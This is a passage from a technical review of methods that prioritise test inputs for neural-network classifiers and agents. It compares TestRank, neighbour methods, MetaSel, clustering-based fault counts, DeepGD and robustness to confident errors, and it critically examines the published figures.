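Predictions near a class boundary change most easily, so these counts should overlap heavily with uncertainty scores. PRIMA is also slow because every input must run through every altered network. *MetaSel* cites an earlier comparison in which PRIMA took 50 times as long as DSA on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and in which simple scores such as DeepGini consistently did better.

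### Labelled neighbours

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TestRank*, were concerned about errors far from any class boundary, which uncertainty scores tend to miss. They reasoned that an input is more likely to fail if the network has already failed on similar inputs. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a separate network, without labels, to turn each image into a list of features, so that similar images get similar features.
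2. Link each image to the 100 labelled images most like it.
3. Mark each labelled image according to whether the tested network got it right. Train a graph neural network, which passes information along the links, to predict these marks.
4. For each unlabelled image, feed the graph network's output and the tested network's raw class scores into a small classifier that estimates the chance of failure.

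The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes, like CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the researchers trained network A on a random sample and networks B and C on samples with uneven numbers of images per class. The table gives the percentage of checked images that failed, averaged over budgets up to the total number of failures. A perfect ranking scores 100.

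| Network | DeepGini | Neighbours only | TestRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, A | 67.5 | 51.4 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, B | 67.8 | 58.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 71.2 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| SVHN, A | 63.5 | 44.2 | 66.1 |
| SVHN, B | 63.9 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| SVHN, C | 81.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| STL-10, A | 69.7 | 60.1 | 79.0 |
| STL-10, B | 72.9 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| STL-10, C | 73.3 | 79.6 | 88.7 |

TestRank beat DeepGini on all nine networks, by an average of 7 points on the A networks and about 14 on the others. The researchers found that many of network C's errors were in two classes that had too little training data. A ranker with labelled examples can learn such a pattern quickly, but so could a developer who calculated the error rate for each class.

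The scores count all errors without separating them by distance from a boundary, so they don't show how many of the extra failures were far from one, which was the original concern. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated every failure as equally important, and they leave differences in impact to future work.

The comparison with DeepGini does not count the labelled examples that TestRank learns from. For CIFAR-10, TestRank learned from 8,000 labelled images, while checking the top 1% of the unlabelled pool would take only 310 labels. At an error rate of about 30%, those 8,000 images would already have revealed some 2,400 failures. Leaving them out is reasonable for a team that has old test results, but a team starting from nothing would have to count the 8,000 labels too.

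### The same idea without labels

*In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* questions whether learning from earlier failures is necessary, since its neighbour method also uses similar inputs but needs no labels. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a horse as a bird with 99% probability, but correctly labelled the five most similar photographs as horses, each with at least 99%. Averaging the photograph's probabilities with those of its neighbours gives "bird" and "horse" about 50% each and raises DeepGini from 0.02 to about 0.5. The method can therefore find a confident error without any example failures, as long as the network is right about the neighbours.

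The paper compares eight variants of the neighbour method with TestRank on 15 networks. The best variant for each network had a higher APFD than TestRank on 12 of them. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results exaggerates the method's advantage only slightly, since a single variant, which uses the highest probability and a separately trained feature extractor, had a higher APFD on 11. The four networks where that variant had a lower APFD are all B or C networks, perhaps because labelled failures are more informative when some classes are much weaker than others. The neighbour method took between 2 and 50 seconds per dataset, and TestRank took between 110 and 875.

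TestRank's results suggest that much of its advantage came from the separate feature extractor. When the researchers replaced the extractor with the tested network's own layers, the score fell by an average of 9.3 points across six networks. (The paper reports 6.2, apparently because it divides the total by nine instead of six.) Without the extractor, TestRank did worse than DeepGini on two of the three STL-10 networks, even though it still had its labelled examples.

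### Second opinions from other networks

Demir and colleagues proposed a simpler learned ranker in 2024, called a meta-model. They train several more networks with the same design as the tested one but different random starting weights, and count how many disagree with the tested network's prediction. A logistic regression combines this count $v$ with an uncertainty score $u$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 u + w_2 v)}}$$

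The three weights come from labelled examples. Suppose they are −3, 4 and 0.5. An input with an uncertainty of 0.02 but six disagreeing networks then gets a failure probability of about 0.52, while one with an uncertainty of 0.5 and no disagreement gets 0.27. The meta-model can therefore rank a confident prediction above an uncertain one, if the other networks don't make the same mistake.

*MetaSel* applies a similar idea to fine-tuned networks, which developers make by training an existing network further on a smaller set of examples from the setting where they want to use it. The method compares the fine-tuned network's predictions with the original's. If the two predictions for an input differ, fine-tuning has probably moved a class boundary nearby, and the method assumes that errors are more common there.

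MetaSel is a small neural network. For each image, it takes in the raw class scores of both versions, the differences between those scores, whether the two predictions match, and two measures of how closely the image resembles each version's training data. It learns from the labelled images used for fine-tuning, plus any images from the original network's test set that look enough like the new data. The fine-tuning images alone would be a poor record of mistakes, because there are few of them and networks tend to make fewer mistakes on images they trained on.

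The study covered 68 fine-tuned image classifiers. The new data came from corrupting the original images, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness. On the 23 classifiers with medium corruption, MetaSel closed an average of 28% to 33% of the gap between the best rival method and a perfect selection, at budgets of 1% to 10% of the pool. If the best rival found 80 of a possible 100 failures, closing 30% of the gap would mean finding 86.

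This comparison is demanding because a tester wouldn't know in advance which rival would do best. The meta-model was most often the runner-up, in 43 of the 92 combinations of classifier and budget, but it did very badly on some classifiers. Against the meta-model alone, MetaSel closed 33% to 46% of the gap.

*Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (2024) trains a ranker on features that describe how the network's behaviour on each input changed as the network was trained. The ranker beat seven other methods in tests on eight combinations of data and network.

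### The argument from missing examples

All these rankers learn from failures that somebody has already found, which is a problem for a tester looking for something rare and dangerous:

1. A learned ranker needs example failures.
2. A rare dangerous behaviour provides few examples or none.
3. Without examples of a behaviour, a ranker favours failures that resemble the ones in its record.
4. A learned ranking will therefore tend to put rare dangerous behaviours too low.

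The TestRank results in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* support the claim that rankers need examples of failures. Each network's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many of its labelled images were failures. By this estimate, two very accurate digit classifiers had only about 220 and 290 failures, and TestRank's APFD on them was 3.8 and 4.8 points below DeepGini's. The other 13 networks had between about 500 and 2,600. TestRank beat DeepGini on 11 of them and was at most 0.3 points behind on the other two. Two classifiers are not much evidence, and the number of examples needed must depend on the ranker. The meta-model has only three weights to learn, so it should need far fewer.

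Whether a team's record contains examples of a rare behaviour depends on how the team built it. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ per input, a random sample of $N$ inputs contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^N$. A sample of 8,000 inputs has a 45% chance of containing no example of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and a 92% chance if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000. But developers can also add incident reports to the record, or stage unusual situations in a simulator. This weakens the second premise only for dangers that somebody has seen or imagined.

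The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The same paper also tested TestRank on adversarial images after it had learned from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 photographs, TestRank led DeepGini by nearly 5 points on ordinary data but trailed it by 9 and 7 points on adversarial data, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise only familiar failures. However, on adversarial images of digits, clothing and house numbers, it beat DeepGini by an average of about 4 to 8 points, so some of what it learned carried over. Even on these images, a surprise score or a version of the neighbour method always did better.

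The third premise is also weaker for the meta-model and MetaSel, because they learn how disagreement and uncertainty relate to failure rather than what failing images look like. An entirely new kind of error can still cause disagreement, but neither method can detect a failure if every network confidently makes the same mistake.

### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

Examples of failures can also come from a different system. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for an agent's rare failures by learning from the failures of its weaker, earlier versions. The agents were networks that chose a series of actions and were trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards.

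One agent drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. The other kept a simulated human body standing from a random starting posture, and a fall counted as the failure. A typical finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, or episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000. Running it for another 300,000 would have produced about three falls, far too few to train a predictor. But earlier versions had fallen much more often, and the training records already contained those falls. The method was:

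1. For each training episode, take the starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage.
3. Draw many new starting conditions at random, and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Run the finished agent from there. If it succeeds, go back to step 3.

This is a form of test prioritization that uses a fast prediction to choose which slow simulations to run first. The simulator determines whether each test fails, so nobody has to label the tests.

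Uesato and colleagues explain why weaker agents can help with a simplified model. Suppose the chance of failure is a product of two factors,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ depends only on the starting condition $x$, and $h$ only on the version of the agent, $\theta$. A weak driving agent might crash on 50% of tracks with a hairpin bend and 5% of gentle ones. If the finished agent is a thousand times safer, it crashes on 0.05% and 0.005%. The right ranking is the same for both, with the hairpins first, so the predictor can learn $g$ from the weak agent's many crashes. It doesn't need an accurate value of $h$ for the finished agent, because $h$ doesn't affect the order.

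The researchers tested five agents of each kind. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as a median with the range in brackets.

| Agent | Random testing | Learned predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

The time saving was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For a typical humanoid agent, random testing would have needed 77 hours to find a fall. The predictor needed 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times faster. For driving, the overall speedup was 27 times.

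Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one of the five agents the old conditions no longer caused any falls. The learned predictor needed only 33 episodes, so it must have learned something more general than a list of past failures. This is good evidence against a strong version of the third premise, that a ranker can find only what its record already contains.

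But the search stops at the first failure, so a fast search may keep finding the same kind of failure. The researchers also used the predictor to estimate failure rates by weighting the samples, and most estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate once there were enough episodes. They take this as a sign that the predictor reached all kinds of failure, but it could have missed a kind that makes up a small share of failures and still produced estimates that close.

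### Whether weak and strong versions fail alike

The method relies on earlier agents failing "in related ways" to the final one. Uesato and colleagues say it won't be enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier agents. Their two simulations were favourable cases, because each had a single, simple definition of failure and the weak and strong agents were doing the same task.

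The assumption could fail when a stronger version does things that a weaker one can't. A poor driving agent that never goes above 50 kilometres an hour leaves no record of skidding at 150. Its records might even be misleading if they are full of slow crashes in tight bends, while the better agent crashes only in fast, gentle bends. In the simplified model, the ranking of starting conditions then changes with the version, so $g$ and $h$ no longer separate.

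Later rankers offer some indirect evidence that older versions are informative. MetaSel and the checkpoint method of Liu and colleagues use earlier states of a network, as does the ranker based on training dynamics, and all three beat most or all of their rivals. But MetaSel and the checkpoint method mainly measure whether the versions disagree about an input, not whether they fail on the same kinds of input. Their scores also count ordinary misclassifications, without singling out rare or severe ones.

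A more direct test would be to sort a strong system's rare failures by cause and count how many of those causes already appear in the records of weaker versions. For the runway network, the developers could run saved earlier versions on images of wet concrete in low sun. If those versions often mistook seams for the centre line, their errors would provide the missing examples. If the mistake appeared only late in training, after the network had learned to follow faint or worn lines, the older records would contain no examples of it.

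## Whether the failures found are different or repeats

Most of the results so far are counts of failures, which may all come from a few faults. To estimate how many faults a method reveals, researchers cluster similar failures and count each cluster as one fault.

### Grouping failures by clustering

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* sets out a procedure for images that later studies of test selection have reused or adapted:

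1. Run the network on labelled training and test images, and collect every image it gets wrong.
2. Describe each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large collection of photographs. Add the correct class and the predicted class.
3. Compress the features with UMAP, a technique that reduces many numbers to a few while keeping similar items close together.
4. Run HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions of points and makes each one a cluster. It labels points in sparse regions as noise.
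5. Repeat with different settings, and keep the result with the most compact and best separated clusters.

Across six combinations of dataset and network, the number of clusters ranged from 85 to 187.

If the failures in a cluster share a cause, correcting some of them should correct the rest. To check this, the researchers took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of them correctly on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the failures in other clusters.

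Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on three randomly chosen clusters from each of four datasets. Accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the cluster used for retraining, and by 16 to 32 points on the others.

These results show that the clusters are not arbitrary, but are weaker evidence that each cluster has its own cause. Retraining on 4s misclassified as 9s would probably help with similar 4s even if the original errors had several causes. The clustering also used the correct and predicted classes as features. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, which is close to the number of clusters for some of the networks. A useful control would be to group the failures by correct and predicted class alone and repeat the retraining. If the gains were just as large, the rest of the procedure would add little.

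The features also come from VGG-16, not the network under test, so they describe how the images look rather than how the tested network processes them. If a clothing classifier ignored the bottom edge of every image, its errors on boots and long coats would have the same cause but would probably end up in different clusters.

The number of faults counted also depends partly on the tools used to cluster the failures. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of clustering misclassified film reviews, using the average of two quality scores that run from −1 to 1. The average was 0.92 with features from RoBERTa, a language model, and 0.11 with features from BERT, an older model of the same type.

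### Choosing varied inputs

If similar failures share a fault, a tester might find more faults by choosing inputs that differ from each other. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* measures variety by geometric diversity:

$$\text{GD}(S) = \det\bigl(V_S V_S^{T}\bigr)$$

Each row of $V_S$ holds the features of one input in the set $S$. For two inputs with two features each, the diversity is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two rows form. Inputs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Inputs with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly the same and have a diversity of only 0.01, while two identical inputs have a diversity of zero.

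The researchers drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images, 60 of each size, and compared each set's diversity with the number of faults, or kinds of error, it revealed. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39. Most of the correlations for neuron coverage were not statistically significant. In preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant relationship with the number of errors. More diverse test sets therefore had a fairly weak tendency to contain more kinds of error, but not more errors in total.

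*Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes ATS, a method that selects inputs for variety in the network's outputs rather than in the images. It builds the test set step by step, favouring uncertain inputs whose class probabilities differ from those of the inputs already chosen. If the set already contains several digits that could be a 4 or a 9, a digit that could be a 3 or an 8 adds more variety than another possible 4 or 9. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of classes, so ATS is impractical when there are many.

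*DeepGD* combines DeepGini with geometric diversity. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations:

1. Create 700 random test sets of the required size.
2. Make new sets by joining the most uncertain inputs from pairs of existing sets.
3. In many of the new sets, replace a few inputs that have low uncertainty and add little diversity.
4. Keep the best sets, and repeat for 300 generations.
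5. Among the sets that no other set beats on both scores, choose the one closest to the highest values of both.

To compare methods, the *DeepGD* study used the fault detection rate:

$$\text{FDR}(S) = \frac{\text{faults revealed by } S}{\min(\text{size of } S,\ \text{faults in the whole pool})}$$

A set of 100 images that reveals 40 of 187 faults scores 40%, because 100 images can reveal at most 100 faults. The table gives the average rate, in percent, over the same six combinations of dataset and network:

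| Method | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47.3 | 58.2 | 72.0 |
| One minus the highest probability | 44.2 | 55.8 | 70.2 |
| ATS | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 |
| DeepGini | 42.3 | 53.7 | 67.8 |
| DSA | 30.2 | 42.5 | 56.2 |
| Random choice | 11.8 | 20.7 | 30.8 |

DeepGD was best or joint best in all 18 comparisons. But ranking by uncertainty alone found nearly as many faults, so the inputs it chose can't have mostly repeated the same ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, the 100 images with the highest DeepGini scores, which measure uncertainty, revealed 54 different faults. Ranking by the network's highest class probability, which ignores variety, did better on average than ATS at every budget.

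DeepGD's lead over ranking by the highest probability was only two to three points, and part of it may come from the scoring, because DeepGD chooses varied images using VGG-16 features and the clustering uses the same features to decide whether failures are different. A fairer test would count faults using features from another network.

### Fifteen methods on 30 pools

Zhang and colleagues counted both failures and clusters for a much wider range of data. They used handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps that a network must classify as harmless or malicious, and road images from which a network predicts a steering angle. They tested 13 networks on 30 pools built from these data. Thirteen of the pools contained ordinary test data, and the other 17 had some kind of distribution shift: corrupted inputs, adversarial inputs, newer apps, inputs from another source, or an unusual mix of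 classes.

The 15 methods chose inputs from each pool at four budgets: 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Five methods work only for classifiers and could not be used on the eight pools of road images, which leaves 1,640 combinations of method, pool and budget. The results below are averages over the four budgets, so they correspond to about 125 checked inputs.

On the 22 classification pools, DSA found an average of 105 failures, compared with about 59 each for DeepGini and entropy and about 16 for random choice. It found the most failures at all four budgets. DSA also reached the most clusters, averaging 10.2, while DeepGini and entropy reached about 7 and random choice about 3.

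The results behind these averages differ greatly between types of data. The next table shows a few of the pools, with failures first and clusters second. It includes DAT, a 2022 method for choosing retraining data that applies DeepGini to familiar inputs and picks unfamiliar ones at random.

| Pool | Random | DeepGini | DSA | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 network | 1 / 0 | 51 / 8.3 | 60 / 11.8 | 0.8 / 0 |
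| Android apps, half from a later year | 2.8 / 0 | 56 / 10.0 | 120 / 16.0 | 2 / 0 |
| Film reviews, 50 to 200 checked | 18 / 3.8 | 63 / 3.0 | 119 / 2.5 | 31 / 7.5 |
| Film reviews, 500 to 1,000 checked | 109 / 2.8 | 356 / 2.3 | 610 / 2.7 | 193 / 16.7 |

On film reviews, a method could find more failures without finding more faults. With the larger budgets, DSA found more than five times as many failures as random choice but slightly fewer clusters. DAT found less than a third as many failures as DSA but about six times as many clusters. DAT found the most clusters on seven of the eight film-review pools.

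On ordinary digits and apps, the methods that found the most failures also found the most clusters. LeNet-5 was right on 98.7% of the digits, so random choice found only one failure on average, and DAT did no better. When half the digits were adversarial, the results were more like those for film reviews. All 125 inputs that DSA chose were failures, but they formed only 6.8 clusters. DeepGini's 118 failures formed 16.5 clusters, and the 61 from random choice formed 11.3.

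Some of this may come from the clustering algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used DBSCAN, which links points within a fixed distance of each other and treats isolated points as noise. Their counts suggest that they ran it separately on each method's failures. In that case, finding more failures can reduce the number of clusters. Suppose the failures lie at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 on a line, and DBSCAN links points that are 1 apart. They form two clusters. Finding three more failures at 4, 5 and 6 joins them all into one cluster.

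Merging could therefore explain why DSA's 610 failures on film reviews formed so few clusters. It doesn't explain why DAT reached so many more clusters than random choice, which found fewer failures and still had only 2.8 clusters. Clustering all the failures in the pool once and then counting how many of those clusters each method reaches would avoid the problem. *DeepGD* counted faults this way.

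A few of the published cluster counts can't be right. For one pool of apps, nine of the 15 methods have more clusters than failures. Two film-review pools have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods, although their failure counts differ. The failure counts are therefore more reliable than the cluster counts, and small differences in cluster counts mean little.

### Neuron coverage on steering angles

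Neuron coverage gave the best results for predicting steering angles, although it ranks inputs poorly for classifiers. It was in the top statistical group for the number of failures found on six of the eight pools, and for the number of clusters also on six. On average it found 66 failures in 11.9 clusters, while random choice found 38 in 7.5. But with one network on ordinary road images, it found fewer failures than random choice.

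Neuron coverage was compared with fewer methods on this task than on the others, because DeepGini, entropy and DSA need a classifier. The lowest of the eleven error thresholds is zero degrees, and almost any prediction counts as a failure at that threshold. This adds about 11 failures to every method's average and makes the relative differences between methods look smaller.

One possible explanation is that images that activate many neurons tend to show sharp bends or complicated scenes, where steering errors are larger. Researchers could test this by comparing neuron coverage with a simple rule that picks the images with the largest predicted steering angles. If the simple rule did equally well, the result would be due more to the roads in the images than to neuron coverage itself.

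### The disagreement over DSA

Zhang and colleagues recommend DSA for finding faults in classifiers, but Weiss and Tonella found that DSA was worse than DeepGini at ranking failures on all eight of their test sets. *DeepGD* also reports a lower fault detection rate for DSA than for DeepGini in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and an equal rate in the other.

Some of the disagreement could arise because the studies measure different things. APFD scores the whole ordering, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 50 to 200 inputs. The first 200 of 25,000 film reviews have almost no effect on APFD, so a ranking could start extremely well and still get a mediocre score. But *DeepGD* also used small budgets, of 100 to 500 images, and DSA did poorly there too.

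On the three pools of ordinary digits, DSA and DeepGini each found about 61 failures. DSA's large lead came from the other pools. On corrupted digits, for example, it found 115 failures and DeepGini found 77. Weiss and Tonella also tested corrupted digits, but in their test DSA's APFD was 18 points below DeepGini's.

The results for tasks with two classes are particularly surprising. DeepGini picks film reviews to which the network assigns a probability of about 50%, so about half of them should be failures, and half were. But 95% of the reviews that DSA picked were failures. With only two classes, reversing the network's answers on those reviews would make 95% of them right. Since DSA doesn't use the correct labels of test inputs, it could then be used to correct the network as well as to test it.

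A programming mistake could produce figures like these. If the code compared each test input with training inputs of its correct class instead of its predicted class, misclassified inputs would usually get high scores, because they tend to lie far from their correct class. This is speculation, and the researchers' choice of networks or layers may be a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, and *DNN-TIP*, a public library of ranking methods, contains another implementation of DSA. Running both on the same networks and comparing the scores input by input should show where the difference comes from. Until the conflict is resolved, Zhang and colleagues' results are not a good enough reason to prefer DSA.

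### The case for aiming at errors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that testers should aim directly at errors and not at variety. Their argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary programs are complicated and can contain many types of bug in many places, so it makes sense to run varied tests.
2. Programmers who are looking for one type of bug do better with directed tests, which aim at that bug. For example, a tool that looks for timing errors between parallel processes should favour tests that run those processes together.
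3. A classifier uses only a few simple operations and has one relevant type of bug, a wrong class.
4. Testers should therefore prefer inputs that bring the network closer to a wrong class, however similar those inputs are.

One of their scores measures this closeness by the margin between raw class scores:

$$\max_{j \neq i}\bigl(z_j(x') - z_i(x')\bigr)$$

Here $x'$ is an altered version of a labelled image, and $i$ is the correct class. Suppose the network gives an image of the digit 7 a raw score of 5 for the correct class and 4 for its closest rival, so the margin is 4 − 5 = −1. Blurring the image might change the margin to −0.3, and rotating it might change it to +1. The rotated image would rank first because it has the highest margin, and any positive margin means the network misclassifies the image.

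Wang and colleagues tested six such scores on four image datasets. They altered each image in many ways, kept the version that a score ranked highest, and repeated this up to five times. The directed scores consistently led to more errors than neuron coverage, a version of ATS and another measure of diversity. The difference was greatest when the alterations were too small for a person to notice. In those cases, the diversity measures' top-ranked images hardly ever caused errors.

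This is strong evidence for the task studied, finding a change to a labelled image that makes the network fail. Ranking unlabelled inputs is a different task, because the margin above requires the correct class. Without labels, the closest substitute is the margin between the predicted class and the next-highest-scoring class, which is an uncertainty score.

The experiments also measured success by the number of errors, so they can't show whether aiming at errors finds more faults. Step 3 is the weak point of the argument. A classifier always fails by choosing a wrong class, but this can happen for many separate reasons, just as a program can crash for many reasons. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs examples of each.

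In the *DeepGD* results, choosing images likely to cause errors found three to four times as many faults as random choice in the first 100 images, and adding diversity improved the result only slightly. The exceptions are film reviews and adversarial digits, where the method that found the most errors reached few clusters. A tester can sensibly start with an uncertainty score, check the first labelled failures for repeats, and switch to a method that spreads its choices more widely if those failures look alike.

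### Rare failures left out as noise

The clustering creates a more serious problem for finding rare dangerous failures, because a failure that resembles no other can't form a dense region, and HDBSCAN labels it as noise. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* deleted these failures before counting faults, because they belonged to no cluster and were few compared with the total. Zhang and colleagues' results on the digits show the same effect. Random choice found one failure but no clusters, so it scored zero on the second measure.

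The table shows how many misclassified test images the deletion affected, and how many clusters there were:

| Data and network | Misclassified test images | Labelled as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
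| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

Only 3% to 9% of the failures were deleted as noise, but they could account for a large share of the faults. If each of these failures had its own cause, the number of faults for SVHN would rise from 147 to 360, and more than half of them would have been deleted. This is an upper limit, because some of the deleted images may be unusual examples of a fault that already has a cluster.

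The evidence that clusters correspond to faults is weakest for the rarest faults, because the retraining check covered only the ten largest clusters for each network. The smaller clusters were left out partly because many had too few images to retrain on.

Counting clusters corrects the score for repeated failures, but in the runway example from the start, it would also leave out the wet seam. The 200 intersections would form a cluster and the single image of the seam would be treated as noise, so the pool would appear to contain only one fault. A tester who checked one intersection would have a fault detection rate of 100%, even though the failure that takes the aircraft off the pavement was still at the bottom of the list.

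Testers can avoid this by inspecting every unclustered failure themselves as a possible fault. For the networks in the table, that means reviewing between 56 and 213 images that already have labels, which is much less work than labelling the pool. This helps only with failures already found, so a team that stops early would still miss the seam if the ranking put it last.

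## Errors the model is sure about

The wet seam came last in the runway example because the network's output showed no uncertainty about it. Researchers often call confident errors unknown unknowns, because nothing in the model's output indicates that it might be wrong. These errors are easy to miss because people commonly check only the predictions a model is unsure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that looks for cats in photographs, where nobody checks the photographs it classifies with high confidence.

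### Why a larger budget helps so little

An input's place in a ranking by uncertainty depends on how many other inputs the network predicts with less confidence. Suppose a network assigns at least 99% probability to its prediction for 9,000 of the 10,000 inputs in a pool, and 20 of those 9,000 predictions are wrong. The other 1,000 inputs all rank ahead of these 20 errors, so a tester working down the ranking finds none of the 20 in the first 500 inputs, or even in the first 1,000.

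After that, the tester starts on the confident predictions. Let $b$ be the share of the pool that the tester checks and $c$ the share of confident predictions. If the order among the confident predictions is no better than chance, the expected share of confident errors found is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{b-(1-c)}{c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 0.9, which gives these expected numbers of confident errors:

| Inputs checked | Ranked by uncertainty | Random order |
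|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 5,500 | 10 | 11 |
| 9,100 | 18 | 18.2 |

Random order does better at every budget short of the whole pool. But in practice, the order among confident predictions usually carries some information. An error made with 99% confidence is ranked ahead of every correct prediction made with 99.99% confidence, so a tester may reach it fairly early if the network is extremely sure of most inputs. The errors ranked last are those made with the network's highest confidence.

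### Where confident errors come from

Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the labels in its training data. If a pattern always predicts the label in that data, nothing in training lowers the network's confidence in the pattern, even if the pattern fails elsewhere.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of training data in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates dogs from cats perfectly in this data, so a classifier can learn to use it as a shortcut and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. The lack of white dogs in the training data and the shortcut both contribute to this error.

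Missing examples can also affect predictions about people. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) studied models that predict how well students will do in online courses, and found that confident errors were a critical problem. If such a model confidently but wrongly predicts that a student will succeed, a teacher may not offer help.

Consistent labelling mistakes cause confident errors. Mislabelling handwritten 4s at random only makes the network less sure about them, but if annotators always label one style of 4 as a 9, the network learns to label that style a 9 with confidence. Test labels from the same annotators would hide the mistake.

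Unfamiliar inputs can also cause confident errors. *A3Rank* (2024) describes how strong sunshine can fill a self-driving car's camera image with white pixels and cause such an error.

An attacker can plant a trigger by tampering with the training data, for example by adding pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow sticker and labelling them as speed limits. The network learns to report a speed limit with high confidence whenever the sticker is present, and otherwise behaves normally. An ordinary test pool contains no such stickers, so no way of ranking that pool can reveal the problem.

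### Adding difficult inputs to the pool

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well these methods handle errors that a network makes with high confidence. They compared eight methods for finding failures on five image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), with two networks for each dataset. A journal version, *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, followed in 2025.

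A genetic algorithm produced two kinds of difficult input by repeatedly changing an image's contrast or brightness, or adding blur or noise, and keeping the versions closest to its target. One target was an image that the network classified correctly but with low confidence. For most datasets, this meant that the top class had a probability of at most 50% and led the second class by at most one percentage point. The other target was a wrong prediction with a probability above 95%, or above 50% for CIFAR-100.

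The researchers added enough of these inputs to each pool to equal the labelling budget, which was 10% of the original test set. They scored each selection by its test relative coverage, which is unrelated to neuron coverage. The divisor is the labelling budget or the number of failures in the pool, whichever is smaller, as in the selection score that Li and colleagues use.

The table gives average scores in percent. The last column is the share of the added confident errors that each method selected. MCP, a method from 2020, groups inputs by their two most likely classes and picks the inputs from each group for which those two classes are closest in probability.

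| Method | Original pool | With uncertain but correct inputs | With confident errors | Added errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14 | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepGini | 69 | 14 | 45 | 0 |
| Highest probability | 70 | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 26 | 42 | 1 |
| ATS | 67 | 39 | 44 | 1 |
| MCP | 47 | 21 | 41 | 5 |
| PRIMA | 55 | 30 | 26 | 7 |
| DSA | 61 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| TestRank | 25 | 19 | 30 | 14 |

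Hu and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 52.49% with the uncertain but correct inputs and 39.80% with the confident errors. Both averages include random choice. In the last column, the scores based on the softmax output found essentially none of the confident errors, while random choice found 9%, which is consistent with the reasoning above. TestRank averaged 14%, mostly because it found 87% on one house-number network. It averaged about 6% on the other nine.

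The 39.80% figure is less reliable. For MCP and TestRank, the researchers measured the fall from original scores of 93% and 76%, but elsewhere they give those scores as 47% and 25%. With the lower figures, the average fall is about 26%.

A method's score can fall this way even if it finds as many ordinary failures as before. One digit classifier had 193 failures in the original pool, and DeepGini found 92% of them, or about 178. Adding 1,000 confident errors raised the score's divisor from 193 to 1,000, the number of inputs the tester could check. Finding the same 178 failures would now score 18%, which is what the study reports. For one house-number classifier, the original failures already exceeded the budget, so the divisor didn't change, and DeepGini's score stayed at 57%. DeepGini therefore seems to have found about as many ordinary failures as before, and none of the new ones.

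DSA's result is harder to explain. On the same digit classifier, its scores imply that it found about 158 ordinary failures before the confident errors were added and about 20 afterwards, even though the added errors took up only about a tenth of its selections. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added errors changed the distances between the test data and the training data. But DSA compares each test input only with training inputs, so adding other test inputs can't change that input's score. A programming error seems more likely.

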